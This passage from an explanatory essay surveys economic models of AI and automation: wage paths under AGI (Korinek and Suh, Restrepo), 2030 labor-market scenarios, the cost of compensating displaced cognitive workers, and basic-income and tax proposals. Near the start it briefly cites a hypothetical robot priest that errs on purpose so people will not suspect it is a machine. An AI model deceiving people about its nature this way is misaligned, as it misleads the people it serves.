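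Such reservations may not last. If AI judges are clearly fairer than human ones, it will be hard to justify sending a defendant to a human judge. People may also lose the ability to tell AI from humans. Korinek and Suh imagine a robot priest that makes mistakes on purpose so that nobody suspects it is a robot.

A government could go further and slow automation across the whole economy. Korinek and Suh simulate this for their scenario in which AGI arrives after 20 years, with a planner who cares only about wage growth. The planner does nothing for the first 14 years, because automation is still helping workers. After that, the planner holds automation to the best pace for wages, which then grow exponentially instead of collapsing.

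The policy reduces output only slightly at first. But the slowed economy earns less on its capital, so it accumulates capital more slowly and the loss compounds. Eventually, the economy loses almost 100% of the output it could have produced without the policy.

The incentive to break the rule grows as wages rise, because using the forbidden machine saves employers more money. Trammell and Korinek think permanently steering technology in workers' favor would be very inefficient and therefore difficult.

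### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages. He assumes that computers can eventually do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which an economy must expand to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can keep growing without expanding. Producing energy would be bottleneck work, while live performance might be supplementary.

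In his model, computers eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. A worker's wage then converges to the value of the computing power needed to replace her in her most computationally demanding task. If copying an hour of a surgeon's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $300 of output, she earns $300 an hour. Some supplementary work is still done only by people, because so many are available to do it that it isn't worth using computing power on. That work pays less than the value of the computing power needed to replace them.

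Wages therefore stop growing while output keeps rising with computing power, and labor's share of income goes to zero. This could take a while, judging by Restrepo's figures. He puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a single human brain's at 10¹⁵ or more, so all human brains together still have thousands of times the capacity of the world's computers. He cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

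He also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced what such workers used to produce. In a competitive economy, this move cannot raise total output, so the workers must already add at least that much where they are, and they are paid what they add. The result covers only total wages, and people with particular skills can still earn much less than before.

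The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is compatible with Restrepo's theorem. The main difference is the starting point. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power, and in his model nothing else assists labor. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already make workers far more productive. Full automation removes what machines had added to workers' pay, so the wage falls to what they would earn with no machines, but not below it.

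The theorem does not guarantee that wages stay at today's level, because people in the AI-free zone would need capital. At the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a unit of capital rents for about 0.16 a year and the wage is 1.40. After full automation, the rent is 0.50 everywhere. Producers in a zone that kept the old technology would have to pay that rent too, and could then afford a wage of only 0.50.

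Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs something else in limited supply, such as land, because the zone would have to compete for it. Wages could then fall, although the sum of wages and land rents could not, which helps workers only if they own land. He expects such losses to be limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

The models also differ in how much a worker can gain by changing tasks. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of capital replaces one worker in every automated task, so workers gain nothing by moving from one automated task to another. In Restrepo's model, some tasks take far more computing power to copy, and people who move into those tasks eventually earn more than they did before computers.

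Wages can also fall in his model. If computing power is the constraint, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, workers who can still do that task earn a premium, which they lose suddenly once someone develops an algorithm for it. Korinek and Suh's simulations begin in the second situation, with wages high because machines cannot yet do the remaining tasks.

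Restrepo finds no runaway growth even when AI does all the science. In his model, computing power grows at a fixed rate however rich the economy becomes, whereas Davidson and colleagues let higher output fund faster growth in computing.

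## Who loses by 2030, and how income could be shared

The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 cover only the years to 2030, but they give more detail on who loses. They start from data on how Americans use AI now and separate workers whose jobs AI can affect from workers whose jobs it can't. Korinek and colleagues compare each scenario with a no-AI path, on which GDP grows by 2% a year, and assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

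### What defines a scenario

Five inputs describe AI in production:

- the share of human tasks that AI can affect, weighted by pay
- how often people actually use it on those tasks
- how much it raises productivity each time
- how much of this work it does alone instead of helping a worker
- how many new human tasks appear for each one it automates

Two more inputs set how quickly displaced workers find other jobs. The authors estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and that people used it on about a tenth of those. They base these figures on records of Claude use and a Census Bureau survey of firms, but the values for 2030 are assumptions.

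In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks by 2030 and people use it 40% of the time, so it performs 12% of all the work that people used to do. The gain each time is 0.45 in logarithms, which means that the work costs 36% less. Labor accounts for 60% of the economy's costs, so overall productivity rises by

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

or about 3%. Workers and owners of capital divide this gain between them:

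0.6 × (change in wage) + 0.4 × (change in return to capital) ≈ 0.032

If the return to capital doesn't change, workers get everything and the average wage rises by about 5.5%. In the scenario, however, the return rises by 4.6%, and the wage rises by only 1.9%. (Adding unemployment to the model changes this to 2.1%.)

### Why the supply of capital matters

The return on capital rises because automated work needs computing hardware and other equipment. If new capital is slow to arrive, owners of existing capital can charge more for it. The authors assume that each 1% rise in the return leads to 3% more capital, and also test other values.

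| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its return | Average wage in 2030, substantial scenario | Average wage in 2030, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main assumption) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited, so the return stays the same | +5.6% | +30.1% |

Whether the average worker gains or loses therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured for an AI boom. The authors use a value that is half of an estimate for the very long run, but higher than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They defend it by arguing that much of the new capital is computing hardware, which firms can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

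Automation can also hurt workers when it saves little money. When a machine takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task moves to capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. Such automation therefore creates a large demand for capital but only a small gain to share.

### Where displaced workers go

The model has two groups of workers. The cognitive group, with 62% of all jobs, is made up of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers. The second group is everyone else, including electricians and construction workers. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive group's tasks.

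Cognitive workers who lose their jobs look for work both inside and outside the cognitive group. In normal times, the authors set the effectiveness of searching outside the group at 17% of that of searching inside it, which matches survey data in which one in seven people who find a job changes group. They lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one. One reason is that unemployed managers and professionals have found work outside the cognitive group only 10% of the time, compared with 28% for sales and office workers. Another is that employers in growing occupations take time to advertise all the jobs they need to fill.

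Pay also adjusts slowly. Each year, the cognitive wage moves halfway to the level at which employers would hire every cognitive worker. In the extreme scenario, if pay were fully flexible, the cognitive wage would fall by 42% and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay were very rigid, their wage would end up 2.8% above the no-AI path, but 24% of them would be unemployed.

### The results for 2030

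GDP and wages in the table are relative to the no-AI path.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the work that people used to do, nearly all of it without human help. The average wage among people with jobs still rises, but total labor income, which counts the unemployed as earning nothing, is almost the same as it would have been without AI (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60). The whole increase in GDP goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher.

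People keep most of the work in this model, so wages don't collapse as they do in Korinek and Suh's simulations. AI cannot do any physical tasks, and the economy needs more of them as it grows. Electricians become scarce and their pay rises by a third. The authors leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. A higher average wage in 2030 is therefore not evidence of what would happen once robots could do the electricians' work as well.

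The division of the workforce into two groups is also coarse. The website that accompanies the paper, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, gives nursing as an example of a job that displaced programmers might move into, yet the paper puts healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, in the cognitive group. The website also lists unresolved objections from outside economists. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

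### What the 2026 data show

AI has not yet visibly reduced overall employment in the United States. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the scenarios, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact on the labor market (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026). Unemployment was about 4.1% in September, according to *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026), a Chinese account of a discussion at Harvard. McCrory said at the discussion that AI still seemed to be helping skilled workers more than replacing them. Evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations is mixed.

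We can't yet tell from these figures which scenario is happening. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, and the modest one adds only 0.1 percentage points to unemployment by 2030, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Workers' share of US income fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, as Axios reported in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). That is below the scenarios' starting value of 60%, but the difference is no sign that the extreme scenario has begun, because 60% is a conventional figure and the share has been declining since about 1980.

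### What compensation would cost

In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations earn 31% less in total than on the no-AI path. They would have earned about 37% of GDP without AI, so the loss is nearly 12% of that smaller GDP, or about 9% of the actual one. Korinek and colleagues note that a transfer of this size would be roughly as large as Social Security and Medicare combined. It would leave the rest of the economy more than 20% ahead. (The paper's results imply a gain nearer 50%.)

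Workers' incomes could be harder to protect if AI is less productive. One variant combines the capabilities of the substantial scenario with the job losses of the extreme one and a slow supply of capital. GDP then rises by only 7.2%, and protecting the income of cognitive occupations would take 84% of the gain.

Alex Tabarrok thinks less redistribution will be needed than the 9% implies, because labor income need not fall when labor's share does. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), on Marginal Revolution, he calculates that if AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year and the labor share fell to 22.9% within ten years, a transfer of 5.3% of GDP would keep workers' total income where it would have been without AI.

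This calculation treats labor as a single group. By that measure, the extreme scenario needs no transfer, because the electricians' gains offset the accountants' losses. The 9% is the cost of compensating the accountants. Tabarrok accepts the distinction and gives three reasons that cost is still manageable.

Tabarrok first points out that an accountant who retires doesn't need to retrain, and that a young person can choose another career from the start. He concedes that this will do little by 2030, though it matters over ten years.

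Korinek would also shift taxes from labor to consumption. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Brookings' *Future tax policy*. If workers receive 45% of income and do 45% of the spending, each dollar of tax moved from labor to consumption saves them 55 cents. Moving 5% of GDP would save them 2.75% of GDP. But most of that saving would go to people who don't need compensation. In the extreme scenario, workers in cognitive occupations earn about 43% of all wages, so tax relief proportional to pay would give them about 1.2% of GDP, compared with a loss of 9%. People without jobs would save no tax on wages and would pay more for what they buy.

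His last argument is that governments have paid large sums quickly before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5% of GDP when it abolished slavery. Both are well short of 9% a year, and the British payment went to a group with political power. Tabarrok is right that an economy a third larger could afford the transfer, but voters might not approve it. Korinek and colleagues observe that people who lost work to Chinese imports mostly received no compensation.

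### When work itself should end

Beyond 2030, if machines also learn physical work, there may be no growing occupation left for workers to move into. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) start from three concerns about such a future. Technology may reduce wages even as output grows. Machines may become able to replace people in every kind of work. And labor may become economically redundant, if a machine that does a person's job costs less than that person needs to survive.

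Redundancy could follow replacement fairly quickly. Suppose a machine that can do the hardest human job costs $1 billion, a person's subsistence costs $1,000, and the machine's price halves every two years. The machine becomes cheaper than subsistence after about 40 years. Wages can also fall below subsistence while people remain necessary. For example, if production needs one worker to switch on the machines each morning, a second worker would add nothing to output.

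Korinek and Juelfs then ask how a society should divide work and income if it could start afresh. They imagine a utilitarian planner, who wants to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare and knows what each person can do. The planner maximizes

Σ [u(cᵢ − c₀) + v(1 − ℓᵢ)]

where cᵢ is what person i consumes, c₀ is subsistence and ℓᵢ is the fraction of her time that she works. The function u gives the benefit of consumption and v the benefit of leisure. Total consumption cannot exceed output, F(Σ wᵢℓᵢ, m), where wᵢ is each person's productivity and m is the stock of machines.

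An extra dollar does more good for someone who has less, so the planner gives everyone the same income. A person should work only if

wᵢ × F_ℓ × u′(c − c₀) > v′(1)

The left side is the benefit to society of what she would produce in her first hour of work, where F_ℓ is the marginal product of labor. The right side is the value of the leisure she would give up. As machines make everyone richer, u′, the value of extra output, falls. If machines also make labor less useful, F_ℓ falls too. Leisure remains as valuable as before, so fewer and fewer people meet the condition.

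Suppose each person values a year of free time at half of her income above subsistence. If that income is $40,000, everyone who can produce more than $20,000 a year should do some work. If machines raise it to $200,000, the threshold rises to $100,000, and a person who produces $60,000 a year should stop working.

The least productive people stop working first because society loses the least output when they do, and they enjoy free time as much as anyone. People who dislike their jobs gain more by leaving, and those who love their jobs enough should keep them even if they produce nothing of value. Oddly, the least productive people end up better off than everyone else, with the same income and more free time.

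### Welfare tied to work

Many welfare systems do the reverse. Work requirements push the least productive people into jobs, even though their work is worth least to society in the planner's solution, and the US Earned Income Tax Credit pays only those who earn a wage. Korinek and Juelfs add that unconditional payments also help those who keep working, because some recipients choose to work less, labor becomes scarcer, and employers have to offer better pay and conditions.

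The planner would still subsidize work in two cases. A job may benefit other people, for instance through friendships among colleagues or a more stable society. Or it may benefit the worker in ways she overlooks, such as giving structure to her days. The right subsidy for an extra hour is

(benefit to others + benefit the worker overlooks) / u′(c)

Dividing by u′(c) converts welfare into money. Either benefit can be negative. For example, commuters slow each other down, and some people work long hours when they would be happier at home. In such cases, the planner would tax work.

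Korinek and Juelfs doubt that governments could measure these benefits well, or that paid work will always be the best way to provide them. Losing a job often damages people's health, their families and their children's schooling, but retiring tends to make people happier, even though they also stop working. They conclude that much of the harm comes from how society regards people without jobs, and that new customs could reduce it. But retirees usually have savings or a pension and many friends in the same position, so a 40-year-old who loses a job may not fare as well.

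### A basic income or a share of the machines

If wages no longer cover subsistence, people need another source of income. The median US family's wealth equals only about two years of its income, and nearly half of families own no shares, even through a pension fund. Korinek and Juelfs therefore favor a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone.

They would start with a small universal payment, because for now targeted benefits do more for the poor, and paying every American $1,000 a month would have used up almost all federal revenue when they wrote. They suggest linking the payment to non-labor income, so that it grows automatically if machines displace workers. Applied to the 2026 scenarios, this rule would make the payment about 3% larger than on the no-AI path under modest change and 81% larger in the extreme case. But the payment would not depend on how much each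 person had lost, so a prospering electrician would get as much as an unemployed accountant.

Wider ownership is an alternative. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in 2021 that large companies hand shares to a public fund that pays every citizen each year. Citizens would then share the risks of new technology as well as its profits. As long as wages still matter, Korinek and Juelfs would also steer innovation toward technology that raises demand for workers. 赵 reports that McCrory has suggested a "token tax" on AI use for a similar purpose and compared it to a carbon tax.

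### Objections to the planner

In *Discussion of “Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work”*, Ben Charoenwong of NUS Business School in Singapore argued that several of these conclusions hold only "by power of assumption". According to Charoenwong, Korinek and Juelfs assume that machines will affect everyone, which favors a basic income over targeted support, and that robots are much better than people, which makes work subsidies look wasteful. This criticism is fair, but Korinek and Juelfs make those recommendations only for a world in which labor has become redundant. Their conclusion about the order in which people stop working rests on a much weaker assumption, that extra income matters less as people get richer.

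Charoenwong also questioned the utilitarian standard. Korinek and Juelfs show that even if the planner cares about some people more than others, work still ends once machines produce enough. They add that choosing today's level of inequality would also require a particular standard. The top tenth of Americans consume at least four times as much as the bottom tenth, and under a common assumption about the value of money, only a planner who cared 16 times as much about the people at the top would choose that gap.

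His most serious objection is that the model takes the stock of machines as given, when investors who expect the government to tax their robots may not build them. Korinek and Juelfs can reply that taxes on land and unexpected windfalls avoid this problem, as Korinek and Stiglitz argued. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) have since studied how governments could raise money as labor income shrinks. They find that consumption taxes could become the main source, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). That source could weaken if AI systems absorb a growing share of resources, because people would then consume a smaller share of what the economy produces.

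A real government also cannot see how productive each person is. Under the planner's rules, the most productive people work the longest hours for the same income as everyone else, so they would have an incentive to hide their abilities. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that their ideal ignores incentives. The problem would fade once machines produced nearly everything, because output would then depend little on whether people worked. It would be most serious during the transition, when production still depends on most people's work and many of them already need support.
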